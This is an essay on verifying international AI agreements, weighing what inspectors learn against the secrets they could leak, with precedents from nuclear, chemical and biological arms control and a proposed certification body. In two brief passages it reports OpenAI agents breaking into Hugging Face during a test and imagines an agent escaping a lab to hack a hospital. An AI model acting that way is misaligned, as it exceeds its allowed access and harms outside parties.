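Large training runs take weeks or months, which suits occasional visits. But the same chips in the same racks can run a permitted job or a forbidden one, and an inspector who walks past them will see no difference.

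The centrifuge agreement was hard to reach even among allies. Walker describes how Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands struggled through the first year to form a common position. By late 1981 the British and German governments feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement with the inspectors for the Almelo plant. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews by an American national laboratory, a member of the IAEA's team on the project recalls still negotiating its details in 1985, two years after it had formally ended.

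All six technology holders were allied with the United States. An agreement between the United States and China on access to data centres would have to overcome much more distrust. Still, Walker thinks the painstaking compromise was worthwhile, and that the limited access, together with the three countries' collaboration, did more to limit proliferation than a separate Dutch arrangement would have.

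The best-known leaks of centrifuge technology, to Pakistan and Iraq, came from people who had worked in the industry rather than inspectors. This is encouraging, but a plant has far more employees than inspectors, and the employees see far more, so most leaks would probably come from them even if inspectors were no more trustworthy.

### Managed access

The centrifuge rules are an early example of what negotiators later called managed access, in which the two sides agree in advance what inspectors may see, record and take away. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has the most detailed version. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory if it suspects a violation. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can take steps such as these to protect unrelated secrets:

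- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
- restrict chemical analysis to a yes-or-no test for banned substances and their traces
- let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random, instead of searching them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only some of the inspectors to a particular area

If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way. Without that obligation, a state could hide what the inspectors came to find.

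The test for banned substances is the cleverest of these measures. A full analysis of a sample could let a chemist work out a company's manufacturing process, whereas this test reveals very little more than whether the sample contains a banned substance such as a nerve agent, which is what the convention requires.

The IAEA has similar rules for its wider inspections. The protocol to the UK's agreement with the agency (UK government, 2024) restates the IAEA's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". Under such protocols, a state may ask for managed access to protect sensitive information, as long as the agency can still do its job. These protections evidently don't have to make inspections ineffective. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) knows of no major failure to detect a violation under the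 strongest nuclear verification systems, all of which limit what inspectors may do.

There is less evidence about the chemical rules. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the full set of restrictions would work against a host with something to hide. Limits are also difficult to loosen later. SIPRI concludes from past disarmament missions that inspectors who give up a right under their mandate have trouble getting it back.

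Some of these measures would transfer easily to AI. A firm could cover the labels on its cooling equipment, keep inspectors away from unrelated projects, and let them pick racks of chips at random. Logging off the computers would not transfer as easily, because the computers in a data centre are what the inspectors have come to check, whereas those in a chemical factory are incidental to the inspection.

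Managed access works best when inspectors can check for cheating without seeing the secret itself. An inspector can see the pipes between centrifuges without seeing inside the machines, and can test for nerve agent without learning how a firm makes its pesticide. Inspectors can likewise count chips without learning a firm's secrets. But the evidence of what a training run rewarded is in the code and data that the firm most wants to protect.

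### Why a file is harder to guard than a machine

Khan brought drawings home to Pakistan, which still needed years, special steel and a factory full of precision equipment to use them. According to Baker, inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb. These materials are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. A state that has stolen a bomb design still has to obtain the material without inspectors noticing.

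Someone who obtained a model's weights would not need such a factory and could run the model on ordinary AI chips the same day. The 200 gigabytes of weights in the example model, which has 100 billion parameters, would fit on a pocket drive and take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Training code is far smaller, and rival firms already have the engineers to use it.

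Theft of a file is also harder to detect than theft of uranium. If several kilograms of uranium disappear from a plant, the accounts eventually fail to balance, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Computer logs may record the copying, but a skilled intruder can alter them. Someone might therefore steal a firm's training code from a monitor without the monitor finding out for years.

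There are few known cases of inspectors passing on weapons technology, but this is only moderately reassuring. It is evidence against the idea that inspection inevitably spreads what inspectors learn. Nuclear inspectors have worked near sensitive equipment for half a century, and the proliferators whose methods are best known found it easier to hire engineers or use published sources. But nuclear inspectors rarely carried away information that was enough by itself to let a country build a bomb. A leak from a monitor that stored training code or weights would be more dangerous.

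Baker expects that states could reduce fears about secrecy to a level they accepted in nuclear arms control, when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Engineers would first have to develop secure ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. They plan for states that will cheat whenever they think they can get away with it.

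Premise 3 is therefore plausible for a monitor that collects training code in its own offices, where dozens of people and every competent intelligence service might get access to it. It is much less plausible for a monitor whose inspectors count chips, run tests on the firm's premises and leave with a few numbers. Such a monitor would still leak occasionally, but mostly about what its inspectors suspect and how they work, as the IAEA did to Iran.

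## When the loss outweighs the gain from monitoring

The fourth premise is that a rival would gain more from the useful secrets a monitor occasionally leaks than a leading state would gain from seeing what its rival is doing. If this premise is false, the leading state might still do well to join despite the leaks. Political scientists have studied a similar bargain between armed rivals, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the fullest account of when it fails.

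### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually prefer to agree on the result and save the money. Coe and Vaynman think rivals rarely do this because the access that lets inspectors confirm a state's honesty also exposes other things, which its rival can then use. The common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they think this is incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors see enough.

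Their model has two states. A does the monitoring, and B might arm. In each period A either acts against B (by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces), which ends the game, or offers B a division of whatever they dispute. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to try to arm in secret. The symbols are:

- **k** is what one attempt to arm costs B, and **λ** is the chance that it succeeds.
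- **τ_c** and **τ_o** are A's chances of detecting an attempt when B is closed and when it is open.
- **W** is what a state expects from conflict. The raised letter gives the state, and the lowered letter shows whether B is newly armed (n), closed (c) or open (o).
- **V_c** is what a state expects if there is no deal, and **V_p** what it expects once a deal has collapsed and punishment follows.
- **δ** is the value of the next period relative to this one. The disputed stake is worth 1 per period, so its total value over time is 1/(1 − δ).

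A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions. The first keeps B from cheating:

δ[λ + τ_o(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B)

S is the surplus the deal creates, 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B. The left side is the most A can offer B for keeping the deal, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is B's expected gain from arming in secret, minus the cost. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum for τ_o.

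The second condition is the security requirement:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side is the total A and B could get by leaving the deal, A by exploiting what it saw and B by shutting out the inspectors and arming. (The 1 is the current period's stake, which they have already divided.) If this total exceeds everything there is to share, no division will keep both in the deal. W_o^A grows as B reveals more, so this condition sets a maximum for τ_o.

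A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection reveals only whether B is cheating, some deal always exists, however tempting cheating is. Detection never has to be perfect. In an online appendix, they show that the main results hold when both sides can arm and both are monitored, as the United States and China would be.

In the AI case, B is the state whose firms the monitor inspects, and "arming" means secretly training a forbidden AI system. The model fits this case imperfectly because it assumes that B can undo the damage by shutting inspectors out, since A's advantage lasts only while B is open. That is reasonable if inspectors learn where a palace's guards stand, because the host can move them. But a rival that has learned a training method keeps it after the inspectors leave, so the trade-off for methods is probably worse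 than the model implies.

The model's condition for a deal is also less strict than premise 4 in one way, because it requires only that there be a surplus, no matter who gets it. A leader that loses more than it gains from inspection could still benefit overall if the follower compensated it with, say, trade concessions.

### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers and simpler arithmetic than Coe and Vaynman's. An agreement is worth 12 points to the inspected state. The state would gain 30 points from cheating if nobody noticed and lose 20 if somebody did. If p is the chance of detection, the state expects no net gain from cheating when 30(1 − p) ≤ 20p, or when p is at least 60%.

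Inspectors who read training records expose secrets worth 40 × p points. A device that only measures how much computing a site does exposes secrets worth 10 × p points.

| Chance of detection | Cheating deterred? | Net value with inspectors reading records | Net value with the measuring device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0 | 9 |
| 60% | Yes, just | −12 | 6 |
| 90% | Yes | −24 | 3 |

The state accepts inspectors only up to a 30% chance of detection, but its rival needs 60%, so there is no deal. Both would accept the device at any chance of detection from 60% up. The device can make a deal possible without detecting more than the inspectors would, as long as it reveals less for the same chance of detection.

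The United States faced a similar tradeoff when negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The missiles rode on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused. The American officials then worked out what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories and decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal. In the second round they asked for access to a single production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the others. Both sides signed the treaty understanding that some violations might escape this check.

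Sensors only partly explain why the Soviet leaders changed their minds. According to Coe and Vaynman, the leaders also concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. AI firms could claim to need secrecy for the same reason, and a government that accepts every such claim will overestimate the harm from inspection.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq after 1991, in Europe between the world wars and throughout the Cold War, and calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said, and an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite the need to protect secrets. Their evidence makes a good case that the trade-off is common, but it is less good at showing how often a deal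 would have succeeded without it.

### Three things that make it worse or better

Harack and colleagues say the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a method of checking reveals beyond what it needs to, and how much intelligence services can already see.

The methods behind an unreleased model are among the most sensitive information in AI, and the number of chips in a commercial data centre is usually among the least. But chip counts can become sensitive too. Harack and colleagues point out that an army that regards its chips as part of its military strength won't want a rival to know where they all are. A data centre may also serve an army, a hospital and a bank at once, so an inspector checking one training run could learn about unrelated customers. Coe and Vaynman found an extreme case in Iraq, where the office that had hidden the weapons programmes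 also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate the concealment without learning about his security.

A state can reduce this problem by deciding early to train frontier models in buildings used for nothing else, so that inspectors see less by accident.

The second factor depends on the rule as well as the method. If the rule limits training computation, a monitor needs only one total, and anything else it collects is excess. But even a check that collected only what it needed would expose some of the secret if the rule concerned what training rewarded. Harack and colleagues say that a method that reveals only whether the rule was followed may involve no trade-off, but inspectors have often needed or been given more information than that.

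A rival's intelligence can reduce both the loss and the gain from inspection. If its spies already know everything an inspector might let slip, inspection reveals nothing new. If they can also check the agreement by themselves, nobody needs inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and any competent spy could find it.

AI falls between the two. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but Harack and colleagues conclude that outside observation can't reliably show whether the computers inside are being used within the rules. So the agreement needs cooperation, which exposes things that satellites can't see. Outsiders don't know how many training secrets Chinese or American spies already have.

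### Why dual-use technology is harder to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make agreements hardest. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they compare technologies on two other properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and this exposes more secrets if integration is high.

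Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, as enrichment plants show, but the technology is confined to a few tasks and a few sites. States could therefore accept intrusive inspection without revealing much about the rest of their forces. Five technologies were both hard to distinguish in this way and widely used: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. They call this combination the "dead zone" and found almost no agreements covering these technologies. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

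They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. An observer can't tell a military AI system from a civilian one without studying its inner workings, which could reveal a lot about other weapons and products.

AI was not among the 24 cases, though. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, partly because states have little to gain from limiting them, and AI is largely such a technology. Their forecast therefore extends the theory beyond its evidence. It also concerns limits on military uses, whereas a safety rule that covered every training run above a certain size would not require anyone to tell military runs from civilian ones.

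But governments would probably insist on exempting their armies, as Trager and colleagues do by confining their proposal to civilian AI. This exemption may make the agreement much harder to check, because a state could label a forbidden run as military, and the monitor would again have to find out what a run was for.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, states could agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, which wouldn't require inspecting any models. The disadvantage is that they would detect a violation only after the damage was done.

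### What a leader gives away

If two states open their laboratories to each other on equal terms, the one with better methods will usually reveal more than it learns. Between the wars, American officials similarly thought that mutual inspection with Japan would harm the United States more than it helped, because the Japanese might discover how weakly the Philippines were defended.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Leaked methods would partly make up for that gap.

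Information would flow in both directions. Chinese firms have had to train good models on fewer chips, which gives them a strong reason to invent efficient methods, and an American firm could apply the same methods to far more hardware. American inspectors would also learn about Chinese-made chips.

The leader also risks a leak immediately, because new dangers appear first in its models and the monitor has to look there first. But it gets much of the benefit of monitoring some months later, when the follower's models reach the same ability.

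### Why the powers' interests diverge over AI

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suited both superpowers because the inspections applied to other countries and neither wanted countries such as West Germany to get the bomb. Vaynman and Volpe report that West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would send IAEA inspectors to spy on the Western nuclear industry. West Germany bore that risk, while the superpowers' weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors.

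With AI, that risk would fall on the two leading states, China and the United States, which also disagree about what should stop spreading. They can both want to keep advanced hacking tools from terrorists, but China wants the strongest models for itself, and American policy has been to slow China down.

The institutions are dividing too. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal with a provisional seat in Shanghai. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories by then. In consultations for the UN's dialogue on AI that month, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments would evidently come to an international body hoping to acquire technology,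 as Trager and colleagues expected.

Parties can sign an agreement for different reasons, provided that each expects to be better off. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues from history that policymakers have sought disarmament, stability and advantage over their rivals all at once, as the Nixon administration did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

### What a leader gains

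The most direct gain from monitoring is evidence about the rival. Without it, a government tends to assume the worst, which can be ruinous. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had hidden such programmes before, so a lack of evidence seemed normal. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996. A leader in AI that wrongly believes its rival is about to overtake it may cut safety testing to stay ahead, so evidence to the contrary would be valuable.

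The United States might also gain more from such evidence than China would. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union could learn from newspapers what Americans needed inspectors to find out. The United States therefore favoured inspections, and the Soviet Union resisted them. A similar imbalance could exist today, because reporters, courts and congressional committees reveal a lot about American AI firms and China has fewer equivalents. Chinese firms do, however, publish more of their models' weights.

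Uncertainty about an adversary can make such evidence even more valuable. According to New Books Network's (2026) summary, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* describes how leadership changes and unrest can allow arms control by making an adversary harder to predict.

The other gain from monitoring is safer practices abroad. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in it. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai could likewise reach a hospital in Ohio. If monitoring makes such accidents less likely, the leader benefits even if monitoring never catches anyone cheating.

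Sceptics doubt that governments would act on what they learned. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This is a serious objection because punishment is the deterrent in Coe and Vaynman's model, and they assume that it automatically follows detection. In the invented example above, cheating stopped being worthwhile at a 60% chance of detection. If a monitor detected 80% of violations and the other government responded to only half of those detected, the chance of punishment would be 40%, and the deal would fail.

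Premise 4 compares the expected loss from a leak with the gain from monitoring. Let L be the leader's loss from a serious leak, q the chance of one, and G the value of the evidence and the avoided accidents. The leader loses by joining if q × L is greater than G, which means q is greater than G/L. If, for illustration, the loss from a leak were four times the value of monitoring, the leader should refuse only when the chance of a leak is above 25%. Under the earlier guess about how often staff leak, the chance over five years would be below 25% for a team of six and far above it for a staff of 50.

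Nobody has good estimates of G or L for AI, so we can't settle the premise by calculation. But the comparison shows how much depends on how many people have access and what they can see. L counts only what the rival would not soon have gotten anyway, as premise 2 requires.

### Chinese concerns about foreign access

Chinese officials appear to have said little in public about AI inspectors, so their likely objections have to be inferred mostly from related disputes.

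The closest precedent concerns chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American firm Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to carry location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Some proposals for monitoring AI rely on similar features, so China would probably raise the same complaint if the monitor's equipment were American.

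Chinese officials have also objected to inspections that a rival can trigger. During talks on the nuclear test ban treaty, Chinese negotiators wanted to require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council before inspectors could enter a country, and they opposed using information from spies to justify an inspection. The 1996 treaty requires 30 of 51 votes. In 1993, the United States had accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually allowed a search in a Saudi port with American advisers present. The search found none of the chemicals, and the United States declined to apologise.

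A third worry is that transparency favors stronger countries. Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has said that China's secrecy about its nuclear weapons protects its small arsenal, since an enemy that doesn't know how many missiles China has can't be confident of destroying them all. This reasoning applies better to chips than to training methods. The United States could use a count of Chinese chips to judge how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them.

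Britain had a similar fear in the early 1930s and resisted inspection to hide its weakness. The Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover how far stocks of war material had run down, and the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors could therefore mean that China has a hidden data centre, or that its data centres are worse than people think.

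There is some Chinese interest in solving the problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, says that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on cross-border risks. It calls for research on tools that both countries can trust. It also says that arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry, so the paper is a research agenda and not evidence that either government would agree.

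### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol to add them. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them chosen at random, and admit investigators if another state made a serious accusation.

Negotiations on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to detect or deter cheating, and that it would put American biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk.

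In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Mahley's two complaints were that the visits revealed too little to satisfy the transparency requirement and too much to satisfy the security one. This is plausible because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and its operator can clean it within hours. Harack and colleagues add that effective inspection would have meant gathering information on the civilian biotechnology industry, including possible trade secrets. The United States had the largest such industry, so it had the most information to expose.

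The case is less clear than it looks, partly because American negotiators had themselves pressed for some of the limits that made the visits weak. Commercial secrets were also probably not the only ones at stake. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the US government had run secret biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but a visiting inspector might have asked about it.

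The United States also thought it was giving up little. Harack and colleagues write that the great powers considered hidden violations unlikely to seriously threaten their security, partly because they had nuclear weapons to fall back on. If frontier AI becomes as important as its developers expect, a state that discovers too late that its rival has cheated may have no similar fallback. A government that weighed AI monitoring as Mahley weighed the protocol could therefore agree with him about the loss and still reach the opposite conclusion.

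### The screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende. The country was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but it had put screens around the centrifuges when IAEA inspectors came to see them. Officials said that the navy had developed an unusually efficient design, with a rotor held in place by magnets, and that they had to protect it from industrial spies.

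The claim that the screens protected trade secrets was believable, given the designs that Khan had taken to Pakistan, but it would also have been a good excuse for hiding something else. Some outside analysts suspected that the screens hid a design based on Urenco's, and the screens could in principle also have hidden extra pipes for enriching uranium to higher levels. The inspectors couldn't check the claim without seeing the trade secrets.

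A refusal is evidence of cheating only to the extent that states that cheat refuse inspections more often than honest states do. The US government overlooked this with Iraq, which obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces after it had given up its weapons programmes. But during a visit to Brazil in October 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell said the United States had no concern that Brazil was seeking nuclear weapons. That judgement rested on what the US government thought of Brazil, and an American government would be unlikely to trust China in the same way.

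Brazil and the agency reached a compromise that November. Inspectors could see more of the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, while the machines themselves stayed covered, much as at other centrifuge plants. The plant opened in 2006.

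## Keeping inspection in national hands

According to the fifth premise, every monitor that is strong enough to be worth having will learn useful secrets and leak some of them. Trager and colleagues try to get around this by keeping foreign inspectors out of AI firms. Under their plan, jurisdictional certification, an international body inspects governments, and each government inspects its own firms. They call the body the International AI Organization (IAIO), and it would work roughly like this:

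1. The IAIO writes minimum safety standards in consultation with national regulators, firms and academics.
2. Each participating state puts the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The regulator licenses and inspects the firms in its territory.
4. The IAIO's auditors check that the state's laws match the standards and that its regulator can reliably enforce them. If so, they certify the state.
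5. Certified states refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified states, and they may also refuse to sell AI chips to them.

The regulator would learn most of a firm's secrets during licensing. Under the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch, a firm applying to train a large model would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware in advance. The firm itself would also need a licence, as would any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. American and Chinese firms would each apply to an agency in their own country. The IAIO would mainly need to see each state's laws and its regulator's budget, staffing and record of dealing with violations.

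The Financial Action Task Force judges countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and the IAIO would probably do something similar. Its auditors might then want to read real cases, which could contain firms' secrets. They could read them at the national regulator's office with the technical details blacked out, but that would make it harder for them to tell whether the regulator had understood the case.

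States would enforce certification through trade, as they already do in aviation. ICAO can't ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if the country's authorities don't meet ICAO standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could go further and make such trade rules a condition of certification, so that a state that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. International agreements often fail because no state wants the burden of punishing a violator. Under this rule, states would punish violators by default, and stopping would take political effort. The drawback is that if one large market left the scheme, others might follow.

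Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane. A German company could write an accounting program with the help of an uncertified model, and a customs officer would notice nothing unusual. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to adapt to this.

The reported evidence that such systems work is that 76% of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This suggests that governments will change their laws to keep access to markets, but it is weaker evidence that criminals launder less money.

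Some states couldn't afford a competent regulator, or couldn't protect its files from hackers. They could ask the IAIO to inspect firms for them, while still imposing any penalties themselves. The IAIO's inspectors would then learn secrets after all, though few of these states are home to a frontier firm. It would be more awkward if an American firm trained a model in a data centre in a small country, and that country's government asked the IAIO to do the inspection.

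### Which leaks would remain

Trager and colleagues compare the national regulator to a firewall. If the IAIO's staff never read a leading firm's training code, they can't take it back to their home countries, and a hacker who breaks into the IAIO won't find it there. Board members from rival states also can't obtain files that the organisation doesn't have.

The inspection files would still exist in Washington and Beijing, where they would not necessarily be safe. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. But a state that regulates its own firms runs the risk of such theft whether or not it joins an international body.

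The remaining leaks would come mostly from writing standards. Trager and colleagues think the IAIO would write the best standards if its staff knew the leading algorithms, which a rival also wants to learn.

### Writing standards with fewer secrets

The IAEA had a similar difficulty with intelligence. After the Gulf War revealed nuclear sites that Iraq had hidden, the agency decided to consider information from member states' intelligence services, which feared that sharing it would expose their sources and methods. The agency had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few people see the material, punished breaches and improved its security. Governments could also brief the director general in private, and powerful states used the selection process to make sure they trusted whoever got the job. Trager and colleagues, who include Carnegie, report that *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie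 and Carson, 2019) argues that these measures led states to share more.

Limiting the number of readers should make a leak much less likely. If the earlier guess about how often staff leak is right, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 10% with four readers, compared with 71% with 50.

Governments have much less reason to share information with the IAIO than with the IAEA. A government that tells the IAEA about another country's hidden reactor wants the agency to act on it, but telling the IAIO about its own firm's best training method gets it a better rule that will apply to that firm first. The IAEA also kept its own means of checking what governments told it, whereas the IAIO could hardly confirm how an algorithm works without seeing it. Trager and colleagues expect that leading states will sometimes refuse to share information even when the public would benefit.

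A state could instead recommend a standard without giving its reasons. In the earlier example of a method that makes training ten times as efficient, the US government could simply propose lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could steal the explanation from the IAIO, but other states might doubt that the US had a good reason. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. An unexplained request to regulate smaller training runs would probably get a similar reception, since Chinese firms have fewer chips. The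 US government could make the request more credible by applying the lower threshold to its own firms first.

The US government could also wait to tell the IAIO until the method had begun to spread, but it's hard to know when that happens. If a foreign laboratory would take 12 months on average to find the method, with the same chance each month, there is a 39% chance that the laboratory has the method after six months. The foreign laboratory might keep quiet too, and its regulator would still be applying a threshold designed for older methods.

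A government can also act on what it knows without telling the IAIO. The FAA runs its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities alongside ICAO's audits, and Trager and colleagues think leading states could do the same for AI, using technical knowledge they don't want to share. The researchers also consider making trade depend on whether a state lets the IAIO or a leading state inspect its firms directly. They warn that this would be controversial and might make IAIO certification less valuable.

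Aviation provides some support for getting a second opinion from foreign regulators. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months and killed 346 people, China's regulator grounded the model on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA did. The FAA was one of the most respected regulators in the world, but it had left much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. Foreign regulators could act without Boeing's secrets because everyone could see the crashes, whereas a failure in AI regulation might be much less visible.

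Finally, states that trust each other could set standards in a smaller club. Trager and colleagues expect allies to start sooner, share more, and accept each other's judgement when one of them won't explain a standard. States outside the club would have less reason to follow its rules, so Trager and colleagues suggest combining a global standard with stricter ones among allies. A club of American allies could keep its secrets from Chinese officials by excluding them, but the United States would learn nothing from it about Chinese firms.

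### What the safety institutes share

The nearest thing to such a club is a network of government institutes, formed in 2024, that study and test AI models. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) examines what the British and American institutes, which have the best access to frontier firms, should tell the others. For each kind of potentially useful information, she considers whether it is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could advance capabilities or threaten national security.

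| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluations and for managing risk, software for running tests, definitions of incidents, lessons from building an institute | Helps the other institutes at little risk |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished safety research, detailed test methods, forecasts of capabilities, test results once a model is on the market | Builds trust and skill, but could help someone bring out dangerous abilities, or could damage relations with firms |
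| Withhold from the network for now | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at firms, weights, private datasets, algorithms | Could help a thief, or help a rival catch up |

She adds that trusted allies might still exchange some of the most sensitive items with each other directly.

The IAIO could write quite a few standards using only the information Thurnherr would share by default. Auditing a national regulator would be harder, because the auditors need its detailed methods to judge whether its tests are any good, and she would share those only case by case. She also warns that firms may withhold information from an institute that passes on too much, at least where the law doesn't compel them to provide it.

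So far the network has published the safer kind of material. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members showed each other their tools and discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents. The network has also dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can do this evaluation work without exchanging firms' secrets, but they learn little from it about how well other members regulate.

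### Whether a rival would believe the regulator

The main objection to national inspection is that it brings back the problem an international monitor was meant to solve. If Chinese officials see only an American agency's assurance that OpenAI has kept the rules, they have to trust that agency, and Americans would have to trust its Chinese counterpart. Trager and colleagues themselves quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, on why outside inspection matters. He compared it to the inspection of a lift, and said that if a sign named the owner of the house as the inspector, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

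International sport uses a system very close to jurisdictional certification. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules and checks whether national agencies comply, and the national agencies test athletes. In Russia, sports officials, the accredited Moscow laboratory and the security service worked together to hide doping, and swapped urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA's routine checks did not stop the state from cheating, and it declared the Russian agency non-compliant in November 2015 only after whistleblowers had gone to German television.

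A little arithmetic shows where the weakness lies. Let r be the chance that a national regulator detects a violation by one of its firms, and h the chance that it then reports the violation honestly. If it hides the violation, let a be the chance that the IAIO's auditors find out. The chance that the rival learns of the violation is

r × [h + (1 − h) × a].

In the earlier invented example, cheating stopped being worthwhile at a 60% chance of detection. With r at 80%, h at 50% and a at 30%, the chance of detection is 52%, which isn't enough. Better auditors could raise a to 60%, which would bring the chance to 64%. But if the government itself ordered the violation, the regulator knows about it and won't report it, so the chance of detection is just a. The auditors then have to catch the cheating by themselves, without seeing inside the firm.

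A national regulator's motivation to find violations depends on the rule. A government has its own reasons to stop a firm's AI agents from escaping and hacking a hospital, so its regulator will usually want to find such failures. The regulator has much less reason to look for breaches of a limit on training computation if the government thinks the limit puts it at a disadvantage against competitors. Certification therefore works better for safety rules that each state would want anyway than for limits that hold a state back.

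### American and Chinese regulators in 2026

In 2023, Trager and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect the United States and China to develop highly capable regulators. Neither country would clearly qualify for certification today.

The closest American candidate for a national inspector is CAISI, which took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. It has expertise. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. But as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, neither the government nor the firms are legally obliged to listen to it. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models this year.

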